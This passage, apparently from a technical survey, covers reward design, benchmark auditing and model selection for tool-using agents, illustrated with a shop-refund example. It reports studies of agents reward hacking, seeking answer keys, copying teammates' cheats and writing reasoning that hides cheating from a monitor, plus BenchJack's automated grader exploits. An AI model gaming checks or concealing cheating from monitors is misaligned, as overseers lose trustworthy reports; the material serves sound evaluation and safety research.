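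The full reward is 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise. Any badly formatted step immediately ends the attempt with a reward of −1. Without this format penalty, more than 20% of steps still had format errors after 50 rounds of training, and task completion levelled off below 40%. With the penalty, errors soon became rare and attempts took about 27% less time on average.

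The penalty probably had the side effect of discouraging justified refusals. If an attempt runs over several turns, its rules require at least one successful call besides listing the tools, so an agent that looks at the tools and rightly declines to use them can be penalised. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on BFCL's tests of when not to call a tool fell from 76.4% to 70.8%, though the scores of the 4-billion and 14-billion models hardly changed. A shop that trained its agent this way should exempt justified refusals from the rule, or the agent may use tools that don't fit the request, such as issuing a refund when a customer asked for a larger size.

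### Graded credit for tool calls

Qian and colleagues give credit for each part of a call. Their reward adds 1 for correct format to a score between −3 and 3,

$$R_{\text{correct}} = 6 \cdot \frac{R_{\max}}{S_{\max}} - 3,$$

where $R_{\max}$ counts the matching tool names, argument names and argument values, and $S_{\max}$ is the most the call could earn. A refund call has one tool name, one set of argument names and three values, so $S_{\max} = 5$.

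This reward can score a call to the wrong tool above a call to the right one. Suppose the shop also has an `issue_store_credit` tool with the same three arguments. Giving store credit for the boots earns 4 of the 5 points, while refunding the running shoes earns 3, for the right tool, argument names and order number. Liu, Yin and colleagues fix this with gates, so that a call to the wrong tool earns nothing for its arguments. A call earns 0.4 for the right tool, then 0.3 for the right argument names, then 0.3 if every value is right.

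| Call | ToolRL, including format | MATCH, before format |
|---|---|---|
| Refund for the boots | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Store credit for the boots | 2.8 | 0 |
| Refund for the running shoes | 1.6 | 0.7 |

They compared the rewards on Qwen2.5-7B with the same training examples:

| Training | API-Bank | BFCL, third version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 42.0% |
| All-or-nothing match with the key | 60.5% | 53.9% |
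| ToolRL's reward | 64.3% | 57.7% |
| Gated reward | 66.7% | 59.6% |
| Gated reward and task selection | 72.2% | 62.9% |

Graded credit beat all-or-nothing credit on both tests. The evidence for the gates is weaker, since their lead over ToolRL on API-Bank, calculated from the published percentages, is only 14 questions out of 597. The exact weights seem to matter little, because seven settings scored between 69.3% and 72.5%.

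These rewards suit the format and arguments of single calls. They may be unreliable for whole tasks, since an agent that refunds the wrong pair still receives 0.7. The gated reward also does not penalise extra calls.

### How a recall-only reward went wrong

*One Policy Is Enough* shows what can happen when a reward does not penalise surplus calls. One of its rewards was recall alone, and a call counted only if its arguments were correct. The agent trained on this reward reached 98.3% recall on tool names by making nearly six times as many calls as it needed. About half of the calls repeated a tool it had already used, precision fell to 19.7%, and 97% of attempts hit the limit of 16 calls without giving an answer.

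The agent trained with the recall-based reward had a tool F1 of 32.82, down from 85.62 before training. Three other rewards included precision, and the best of them produced a tool F1 of 95.38. The fairest comparison is with the reward that also checks names and arguments but uses F1 instead of recall. Training with that reward gave a tool F1 of 92.11 with 3.06 calls per question, so adding precision explains nearly all of the difference.

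Adding a reward for the final answer didn't help because the check was too strict. It required each tool result to appear word for word, so the agent lost reward for harmless rounding. Only 57% of the numbers matched exactly, although 92% were within 1% of the right value.

### Credit for near misses, informative calls and plans

An outcome reward treats an agent that stops just before the refund the same as one that does nothing. The Agents-A1 Team separates them by giving process credit to failed attempts only. A language model counts how many items on a checklist each attempt met, and the advantage becomes

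$$A_i = A_i^{\text{out}} + 0.5 \times \mathbb{1}[r_i^{\text{out}} = 0]\, A_i^{\text{proc}},$$

where the program calculates $A^{\text{proc}}$ by comparing the failures with one another. Successes get no process credit, since they have already met the whole checklist.

Suppose one attempt at the shoe return succeeds and the three failures meet 75%, 50% and 25% of the checklist. The success still has an advantage of 1.73, and the failures get 0.03, −0.58 and −1.19, so training hardly discourages the near miss. If all four attempts fail, the entire training signal comes from the checklist, and the attempt closest to success gets a positive advantage. This helps while the agent is learning to reach the refund, but it is risky if the agent gets into the habit of stopping one step short.

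Nobody has published a comparison with and without this credit. The team's tool-calling model scored 82.5% on τ²-bench, compared with 32.5% for the base model in the team's own run. But the base model's official score is 81.2%, so most of the apparent gain may come from the test setup. The team also trained the model by imitation first.

*Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TEPO, a training method that rewards tool calls that leave the model less uncertain. It measures uncertainty by how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, before and after each tool result. In pilot tests with two models, uncertainty fell on average after calls that a judge rated useful and rose after the others. The paper tests two versions of TEPO. One multiplies the answer's score by the share of calls that reduced uncertainty.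 The other gives each of those calls a bonus proportional to the answer's score.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Average accuracy | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 38.9% | 1.97 |
| Share of informative calls | 37.8% | 1.64 |
| Bonus for each informative call | 42.4% | 3.99 |

The bonus raised accuracy but doubled the number of calls. All of the gain came from two maths competitions with 30 problems each. The average on the three question-answering sets was 50.4%, the same as with ordinary GRPO.

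The idea also fits some targets badly. In the shoe return, `find_orders` shows that the order contains two pairs, which may well leave the agent less certain. That call would then earn no bonus, even though the agent needs its result to know that it should ask.

In *SEARL*, Feng, Song and colleagues (2026) reward the agent when a program can parse its plan into a complete list of subtasks. A plan could earn this reward even if it put paying the refund before reading the rules. Their system beat ordinary GRPO on four of seven tests, tied on one and lost on two. The effect of the plan reward is unknown because the system also builds and stores its own tools, and they didn't test the reward separately. They warn that the agent may learn to satisfy such rewards superficially. A reward that checks dependencies before each write, such as reading the return rules before `issue_refund`, would be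 closer to what the shop wants.

### Charging for extra calls

Agents trained only on success have little incentive to avoid unnecessary tool calls. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao et al., 2026) examined 221 attempts at GAIA tasks by two Qwen models and judged that 83% of the attempts contained calls the agent could have dropped or merged. Such calls made up 68% of all calls.

The best-known remedy, OTC, adds a penalty for tool use to the reward, according to the survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026). The results conflict. In *ToolSciVer* (2026), a study of checking scientific claims, adding OTC's efficiency term raised accuracy by 4.2 and 5.1 points on two tests and cut calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per example. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports that OTC lowered exact-match accuracy by 14.2% on a small model, though the methods it compares had different call limits. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong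 penalty early in training can teach the agent to avoid tools before it has learned when they help.

Ye and colleagues identify two ways an agent can drift towards making no calls. First, OTC measures each attempt against the shortest correct one in its group, so the standard tightens as the agent's attempts get shorter. Second, once every attempt in a group makes the same number of calls, the penalty no longer distinguishes them, so it can't correct the drift. When they trained a 27-billion-parameter model with a conventional efficiency reward, it collapsed towards making no calls.

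Their alternative sets a call budget for each task before training. A successful attempt earns

$$1 + 0.5\tanh\big(\gamma(1-u)\big),$$

where $u$ is the number of calls divided by the budget, plus the share of necessary evidence that the agent never obtained, and $\gamma$ sets how steeply the reward falls. (Repeated calls count twice.) A success always earns more than 0.5 and a failure always earns less, so an agent can't gain by failing cheaply.

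With a budget of five calls for the shoe return and $\gamma = 1$, the good run makes five calls and earns 1, while a successful run with ten calls earns 0.62. An agent that finds the order, correctly guesses that the boots are the item to refund, refunds them and sends a confirmation makes only three calls. If the outcome check covers only the refund and the reward has no penalty for missing evidence, this run earns 1.19, more than the good run. A penalty on calls alone would therefore train the shop's agent to skip steps that its domain rules require. If the reward also penalises missing evidence, and the agent never learned three of the four items on the evidence list (the return rules, the customer's choice and the customer's consent), $u$ rises to 1.35 and the reward falls to 0.83.

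They also added a known successful attempt to every group to keep the comparison within the group informative. They trained three sizes of model, each with a sparing and a thorough setting that the user selects in the prompt. On GAIA, five of the six combinations of size and setting made fewer calls and succeeded more often than the untrained model. On four other question sets, the 9-billion-parameter model made fewer calls but answered fewer questions correctly.

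*ToolVision* (2026) addresses needless calls differently, by running each question with and without tools before training, then rewarding tool use only where the tools helped. This suits the decision of whether to call a tool at all, and it avoids penalising calls that the agent needs.

### Credit assignment over a long attempt

Ordinary GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Suppose the agent asks which pair to refund in two of four attempts. It refunds the boots and succeeds in the first, but ignores the answer and fails in the second. The two attempts without a question also fail. The question gets an advantage of 1.73 in the first attempt and −0.58 in the second, an average of +0.58, while skipping the question gets −0.58. Training favours the question on average, but in the second attempt it penalises a good question for a later mistake.

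With enough attempts such errors tend to cancel out. In an attempt with a hundred calls, one number has to cover every decision, so separating the useful ones takes far more data. Researchers have tried several ways of giving more specific credit:

- Li, Wang and colleagues calculate an advantage for each call and apply it to the reasoning just before that call.
- Feng and colleagues compare uses of the same tool across attempts, by the total reward that followed each use. Removing this grouping hurt most of their results more than removing the step rewards did.
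- The Agents-A1 Team trains specialist models and then has the specialist for each type of task score a general model's own attempts token by token. This raised the general model from 68.7% to 80.6% on an instruction-following test and from 76.7% to 79.8% on τ²-bench.

Grouping by tool can mislead because it puts a refund the customer has agreed to with one they haven't, although the agent should act differently in these two situations. Restarting from the same saved point avoids this problem but requires an extra run for every alternative. SURE-Act used this method to train a separate controller without changing the model.

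### Transfer to unseen tools and tasks

An agent trained on one shop may have memorised that shop's tools. To check for this, Wang, Xu and colleagues trained on 526 of their generated environments and tested on three benchmarks not used in training. One of these, MCP-Universe, uses real servers for tasks such as navigation and financial analysis.

| Model | BFCL, third version | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
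|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.9% → 64.5% | 15.8% → 22.6% | 6.2% → 6.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% → 65.9% | 26.4% → 33.5% | 6.7% → 11.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.3% → 70.2% | 36.7% → 39.0% | 8.4% → 12.3% |

All nine scores rose, but the BFCL gains probably overstate what the models learned about using tools. The models had to make every call through an unfamiliar wrapper, which training taught them to use. In this setup, the untrained Qwen3-4B scored 61.4% on BFCL's original single calls, compared with 88.0% for the one Kovalenko and Redchych tested. After training, it reached only 78.6%. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 26.7 points on the simplest BFCL tasks and 1.1 on the hardest.

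Training the smallest model on only 10 environments made it much worse on the benchmarks, 100 brought substantial gains, and 526 brought more. Training on tasks that resemble one benchmark can raise scores on it but lower them on others. A model trained on EnvScaler, another set of 191 environments, scored 39.4% on τ²-bench, better than the 33.5% in the table, but its BFCL score fell from 53.8% to 36.8%. Wang, Xu and colleagues suspect that EnvScaler's source tasks overlap with τ²-bench.

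Gains can also disappear when only the scaffold changes. Wang, Xu and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model to work with a shortened conversation history. On τ²-bench, the trained model passed 22.6% of attempts with a shortened history but 9.4% with the full history, a lower rate than before training.

Hiding tool names can discourage memorising. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained a model on 4,000 examples, a quarter of which had masked function names, so the model had to choose by reading the descriptions. The shop can test for the same skill by renaming `issue_refund` and changing the order of its arguments. It should also use a few tools, such as one for exchanges, only in the final test.

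## Checking that a high score reflects real work

Suppose training raises the shop agent's pass rate on return tasks from 61% to 85%. The agent may have become better at handling returns, but the higher score could also be misleading for any of three reasons, each needing a different fix.

| Cause | Example from the shop | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty test | The check for a late return passes any attempt that leaves the records unchanged | An agent that does nothing passes, or a correct solution fails |
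| Contamination, meaning that the agent has seen the answers or can find them | The training data included the test conversations, so the agent refunds the boots without asking | The agent knows details that the task never gave it, and its score drops on new tasks |
| Reward hacking | The agent marks the return as complete without paying the customer | The trajectory contains an action that satisfies the check but doesn't help the customer |

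The causes can also combine. An agent that searches for the answer key is reward hacking, but it succeeds only if somebody left the key where the agent can find it. If a faulty test rejects every correct solution, cheating may be the only way to pass.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers in SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems taken from open-source projects. The agent writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% of the reviewed tasks, the tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked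 for features that the description left out.

OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, so the 59.4% fault rate among them is too high for the whole set. But even if the other 362 tasks are sound, about 82 of the 500 are faulty, and an agent that solved every sound task and no faulty ones would score about 84%.

The faulty tests also helped reveal contamination. An agent that works only from the description should fail a test that requires an unmentioned name, yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, it mentioned in its written reasoning an option that the project added in a later release. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. This shows that the models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how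 much that raised their scores.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited that too. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, classed 27.4% of the tasks as broken, while human engineers classed 34.1% as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

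If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of them, because the sound tasks make up only 70% of the total. The score alone doesn't show whether loose tests accepted incomplete fixes, or whether the model guessed the unstated requirements or remembered the answers.

An agent with a search tool can also find answers during the test, as seen in the logs of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of contamination: the agent finds pages about the benchmark, the source the question was based on, or the question together with its answer. The third level invalidates the result, while the first is only a reason to read the rest of the trajectory.

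### The audit in five steps

A tester can check for all three causes in this order, starting with the cheapest steps:

1. Run an agent that does nothing. It should score zero. This step would have exposed the flaw in τ-bench's impossible tasks.
2. Run a known good solution. It should pass. One solution isn't enough, because the overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified do accept the original fix. For the shoe return, the tester can try one solution that reads the return rules first and another that finds the order first.
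3. Isolate the grader. The agent should not be able to read the answers, change the checks or alter the evidence that the checks use. The safest arrangement is to grade on a separate machine after the agent has finished.
4. Read a sample of trajectories, including successful ones. If the agent cheated in 5% of its passes, 50 randomly chosen passes will include at least one of these with probability $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%. If it cheated in 1%, the chance is only 39%, so the tester should also read suspicious passes, such as hard tasks solved in very few calls.
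5. Compare the results on fresh tasks and on measures that training did not use. Suppose the trained agent's score falls from 85% to 65% on newly written returns, while the untrained agent's falls from 61% to 59%. The new tasks are slightly harder, but this explains only about 2 of the 20 points. For a separate measure, the shop could track how many customers later dispute their refunds.

Software can do part of this checking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants shortcuts as traps in 89 computer tasks so that a program can detect when an agent takes one, but the program can't detect shortcuts that nobody planted. To find faulty questions, Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* uses statistics to flag those that an unusual number of models get wrong, then has a language model explain what may be wrong with each one. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions had real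 flaws.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned similar advice into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, after studying 17 widely used benchmarks. It asks whether two equivalences hold:

$$\text{the agent has the ability} \iff \text{it completes the task} \iff \text{the check passes}.$$

They call the first task validity and the second outcome validity. Task validity fails when a task has a shortcut or is impossible, and outcome validity fails when the grader is bad. The rest of the checklist covers reporting, such as whether a benchmark's developers disclose its known weaknesses and give margins of error.

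Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity and all ten had gaps in reporting. The next table gives the size of some errors in benchmarks other than τ-bench and OSWorld. In a separate case study, they used the checklist to fix flaws in CVE-Bench.

| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer, paid programming jobs | Grader not isolated from the agent | An agent could score 100% without solving a task |
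| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | Tests cover too few kinds of input | About 31 percentage points too high |
| WebArena, website tasks | Loose text matching and an untested model judge | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
| CVE-Bench, computer security | Some checks pass without a successful attack | 33 percentage points too high before repair |

The SWE-Lancer figure is the most an agent could gain, and doesn't show that any published score was false. The KernelBench figure is stronger evidence because it comes from re-examining code an AI system had already produced.

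The checklist also recommends checking trial runs for unusual patterns. If agents keep failing an easy task, it may be impossible, and if they pass only the hard ones, there may be a shortcut. On CVE-Bench, agents passed one type of task every time, which led the researchers to a bug. Success rates fell by 10% after they fixed it.

### Attacking a benchmark before agents do

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such flaws. Their system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to study a benchmark's code, list its weaknesses and then try to score as highly as possible without doing the tasks. Its attacks can use only the information and actions available to an ordinary agent during the test.

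BenchJack audited 10 popular benchmarks and found 219 flaws in eight classes, including poor isolation, answers the agent can access, weak text matching and excessive permissions. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving any tasks. Most flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark, so one mistake in the grader's setup can matter more than many small bugs.

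Careful human review did not prevent cheating on Terminal-Bench. According to *Every Benchmark is Broken*, each task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 received an average of three hours of human review, and the developers also had an agent try to cheat. BenchJack still passed nearly all of the 89 tasks it audited.

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped almost all of the original attacks, but when BenchJack searched for new attacks, only four benchmarks had lost more than half of their exploitable tasks. These four already had good isolation and predictable scoring. After up to three rounds of attack and repair, their share of exploitable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Some of the other benchmarks need to be redesigned because the agent and the grader share an environment.

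These percentages measure the share of tasks an agent could exploit, not how often agents exploit them. A result of zero means only that BenchJack found no further attack. A tester who repairs a check should still attack it again in a new way, because a repair that stops the old attack may leave others open.

### What model judges miss

Reading trajectories is slow, so testers often use a language model to do it. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a judge misses. The benchmark has 300 tasks and collects three kinds of evidence: the trajectory, logs kept by the services the agent used, and a snapshot of the environment at the end. Programs check fixed rules, such as a ban on emailing people the task did not authorise, and model judges score open-ended qualities such as writing. Breaking one safety rule reduces the whole score to zero.

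On more than 2,000 attempts by five models, Gemini 3 Flash judging alone missed 12 of the 27 safety violations (44%) and 15 of the 118 failures to recover from tool errors (13%) that this mixed grading flagged. With nine more models included, it missed 38.5% of the safety violations and 18.5% of the recovery failures. Two people reviewed the disputed cases from the first five models without knowing which grader had flagged them. They agreed with the mixed grading on all 12 safety cases and 13 of the 15 recovery cases.

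Ye and colleagues' lone judge had the full trajectory, including every tool call, and the grader's code, although they present its misses as a result of grading that ignores the trajectory. It lacked only the service logs and the final snapshot. When given the logs, it still missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms on 50 clean attempts. The judge apparently couldn't apply a fixed rule reliably to a long record. A grader given only the final output would probably do worse, since an unauthorised email may leave no trace in a finished report, but the comparison didn't include one.

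This is another reason for the shop to check fixed rules by program. If it has to rely on a judge to find violations, it should adjust the count, because a judge that catches 61.5% of violations and raises no false alarms will flag about 6% of attempts when 10% actually contain one.

Judges do better on the open-ended criteria. On 300 randomly chosen items, Claw-Eval's judges gave exactly the same score as people 95% of the time. This is less impressive if most items are easy. Suppose the judge and the people each pass 90% of items. They would then agree on 82% by chance, and 95% agreement would amount to

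$$\frac{0.95 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.72$$

on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is close to the 0.71 that Huang and colleagues measured for their judge when it checked claims against web pages.

A judge may also favour models from its own family. To test this, Ye and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.6 as both judge and simulated user on 38 conversation tasks. Claude still ranked first of three models when Gemini or GPT-5.4 filled both roles. But it led by only one task when Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 filled them, which is too small a margin to rule out favouritism. GPT-5.4 moved from third place to second when it was the judge. The choice of judge and user had a much larger effect on absolute scores than on rankings. With GPT-5.4 in both roles, the share of tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in all three runs fell from 65.8% to 34.2%.

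### Why optimising a measure weakens it

A high score is good evidence of real work only while the agent earns it mainly through real work. Suppose that before training, the shop's agent handles 60% of returns properly and gets another 1% past the check through a loophole, so 98% of passes reflect real work. After training, it handles 65% properly and uses the loophole on 20%. The score has risen by 24 points, but only 5 of those points come from handling more returns properly, and the share of passes that reflect real work has fallen to 76%.

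GRPO gives proper passes and loophole passes the same reward, so training reinforces the loophole in proportion to how often the agent uses it. This matters little on an easy task with 90 proper passes for every loophole pass, but on a hard task with only two proper passes for every loophole pass, a third of the successes reinforce the loophole. The recall-only reward in the chemistry study similarly reinforced surplus calls, because they were the easiest way to earn it.

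More training doesn't necessarily correct the problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) used small text-based environments with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. Models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters settled on strategies that earned the visible reward before they had come across the safe behaviour. Prompting the models to explore, giving them longer histories and assigning credit more finely to individual steps did not fix this.

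### How often agents cheat

Measured rates of reward hacking depend heavily on the task. Wang and colleagues cite tests by METR in which o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked the reward in more than 30% of runs. They also cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model that scored 81.4% on SWE-bench but had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the project's history.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) places optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks. Agents exploited them 82.5% of the time on one type of task and 16.3% on another. The rate fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 47.9% with 100,000, possibly because larger datasets make it easier to find an honest solution. These rates are probably much higher than in ordinary work because the shortcuts were planted as bait.

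Agents also look for shortcuts that don't exist. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) ran nine models on 20 difficult tasks from large software projects, after removing later versions of the code and blocking internet access. Nearly every model still searched for the finished answer, usually after a legitimate attempt had stalled, and mostly on the hardest tasks. This fits the arithmetic above, and Gui argues that models learned the habit in training environments that leaked answers, but he did not observe any training. The agents also could not edit the project or run anything that changed it, and some of the searches counted as cheating, such as listing installed software, may have been ordinary attempts to understand the project.

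### Does cheating spread to other behaviour?

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack rewards in its production coding environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. To teach the models about possible hacks, they either described the hacks in the prompt and told the model not to use them, or first trained the model on about 70,000 artificial documents about the hacks.

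With the prompt, all four models learned to hack in most settings, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. The most misaligned of these runs had average misalignment rates of 4.0% to 6.4% across several tests. With the documents, only the two Olmo models learned to hack, and their averages ranged from 5.7% to 12.8%. The "Frame Colleague" test accounted for most of the increase, with a rate of 65% in the worst run.

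The cause is also hard to isolate. For two of the models, the documents raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning. The smaller Olmo model became slightly more misaligned even in a comparison run where hacking was impossible. So hacking can lead to misalignment in other behaviour, but a developer can't assume that it always will, or that a model which behaves well elsewhere isn't hacking.

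Golechha and colleagues also found that in several runs the model reasoned as if it were solving the problem honestly and then submitted a hack. This happened more often when training penalised the model strongly for moving away from its original behaviour. A tester who monitors an agent's written reasoning should therefore compare it with the agent's actions.

### Agents that copy one another

Agents can also learn to cheat without training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one faulty test rejected correct code, and the instructions forbade the only way to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the test.

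| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| A shared record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat that the record labelled "accepted" | 94% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but agents that saw the rejected code still learned how to pass the test. In another experiment, which changed only the label, most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

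Some agents also cheated without first seeing an example. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents working in teams whose instructions lacked that sentence. Unlike some other models, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted.

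Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem within the same conversation, with 70% doing so compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when those networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every problem had a faulty test, so these rates don't apply to teams whose tests are sound.

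### Which remedies worked

In *BAITBENCH*, a general warning in the prompt to avoid strategies that would not work on new data lowered the hacking rate by only 6.2 percentage points, from a base above 50%.

Specific warnings from another agent worked better if they came early. In Vaid's teams, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. A message that named the faulty test and the rule cut this to 12, and a second message cut it to 2. But once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Announcing that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying only from 96% to 68%. A note that the test was faulty cut copying from 86% to 44% for one model, but only from 95% to 81% for another.

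Penalising reward hacking in training can teach agents to hide it. Vaid cites a 2025 study in which a monitor that read the agent's reasoning could detect cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, agents under strong training pressure kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid it. Developers who want a monitor to remain useful as evidence should keep at least one version of it out of the reward.

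The best-supported remedy is to repair the tests and isolate the grader before training starts, since this removes the opportunity to cheat and one of the reasons for it. If the shop's agents share notes, the shop should also delete rejected cheats from those notes rather than just label them. Some faulty tasks will always remain, so agents should earn credit for reporting them. Without that credit, an agent that reports a broken refund check scores no better than one that ignores the customer.

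## Choosing among models, scaffolds and prompts

Once its tests are sound, the shop can use them to choose an agent. Each candidate combines a model, a scaffold, a prompt, a set of tools and limits such as the maximum number of calls. Three models, two scaffolds and four prompts already make 24 candidates, and a score for one may not hold for another.

### How far the scaffold moves a score

Changing only the scaffold (also called the harness) can seem to matter a great deal. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code.

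Most comparisons of models and scaffolds run each pairing only once, so part of the difference they find may be chance. Liu and Han (2026) checked this in *What Does a Harness Buy?* by running seven models in three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified and also rerunning agents with nothing changed. Among the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the scaffold typically changed the result on 13%, the same share as rerunning the agent unchanged. Swapping the model changed the result on 26%.

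| Model and tasks | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, 391 ordinary tasks | 95.1% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, about 445 ordinary tasks | 78.2% | 79.3% | 70.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, same tasks, two runs | 83.4% | 81.8% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 45 hardest tasks, two runs | 52.2% | 45.6% | 60.0% |

No scaffold was best for every model. OpenCode did badly with Qwen, probably because it doesn't continue a response that gets cut off at the length limit. Responses were cut off in 34 attempts, and all but one of those attempts failed. But OpenCode came first with DeepSeek on the hardest tasks. Cost varied more than success. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in how many tasks the model solved.

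Scaffolds seem to matter more outside coding. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4-mini on GAIA in five ready-made scaffolds, and its score ranged from 17.2% to 50.8%. They used the scaffolds unmodified and counted timeouts as failures, so some of that range reflects how well each scaffold suited the task. On τ-bench's retail tasks, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 26.7 points. But that difference amounts to four tasks out of 15, and chance alone could account for about two.

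Changing the scaffold can also change how the models rank. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* measured how well model rankings agree between scaffolds, with 1 meaning full agreement. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench but 0.151 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues had found that, on Online Mind2Web, Claude models did better in one scaffold and OpenAI's models in another. The shop should therefore test the pairings it could use, because combining the best model from one leaderboard with the best scaffold from another may produce a pairing that nobody has tested.

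### A procedure for choosing

1. Write down each candidate's full configuration, including software versions, and don't change it during the test.
2. Reject every candidate that breaks a hard limit, such as a maximum rate of harmful errors.
3. Run the rest on the same set of selection tasks, more than once, and compare them in pairs.
4. Choose one, taking cost into account.
5. Run the chosen agent and the shop's current agent on a separate set of test tasks, and report those scores.
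6. Give the chosen agent a small share of real returns.

A paired comparison in step 3 uses only the tasks on which two agents differ. Suppose agent A passes 66 of 100 tasks and agent B passes 60. A alone passes ten tasks, B alone passes four, and they get the same result on the other 86. If the agents were equally good, each of the 14 disagreements would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as ten to four would happen about 18% of the time. A's six-point lead is therefore weak evidence that it is the better agent.

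Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. Their DeepSeek runs also show the reason for the repeats in step 3. In the first run on the ordinary tasks, the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by a statistically significant 3.4 points. With both runs combined, no difference was significant.

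### Why the best of ten scores is too high

Suppose the shop tests ten agents once each on 100 tasks, and every one of them has a true success rate of 60%. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.049,$$

or 4.9 points. The highest of ten independent scores lies, on average, about 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, so the winner should score about 60 + 1.54 × 4.9 = 67.5%. The shop would see an improvement of 7.5 points that doesn't exist.

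| Agents tested | Tasks | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 67.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 72.3% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 62.4% |

The illusion is somewhat smaller when all the agents attempt the same tasks, because their scores then tend to rise and fall together.

A fresh test set corrects the winner's inflated score because the luck that put it first doesn't carry over to new tasks. The winner's score on 100 new tasks will average 60%. It still has a standard error of 4.9 points, but it is now as likely to be too low as too high. This works only once, because if the shop dislikes the result and tries the runner-up on the same test set, it is selecting on that set too.

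Choosing the top scorer is still sensible when the agents differ in their true rates. Suppose these rates vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 4.9 points, the same as the noise. The winner should then score about 70.7% and have a true rate of about 65.3%, so about half of its lead over the 60% average is real.

Ursekar and colleagues saw the same pattern in 162 automated searches for better scaffolds. In 115 of them, the final scaffold's test score was below the best score seen during the search. They caution that some of the test sets may have been harder.

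### Searching for a better prompt

Developers can improve an agent without changing the model's weights by having software search for a better prompt. The best-known method is GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced. It starts with the developer's prompt and repeats these steps:

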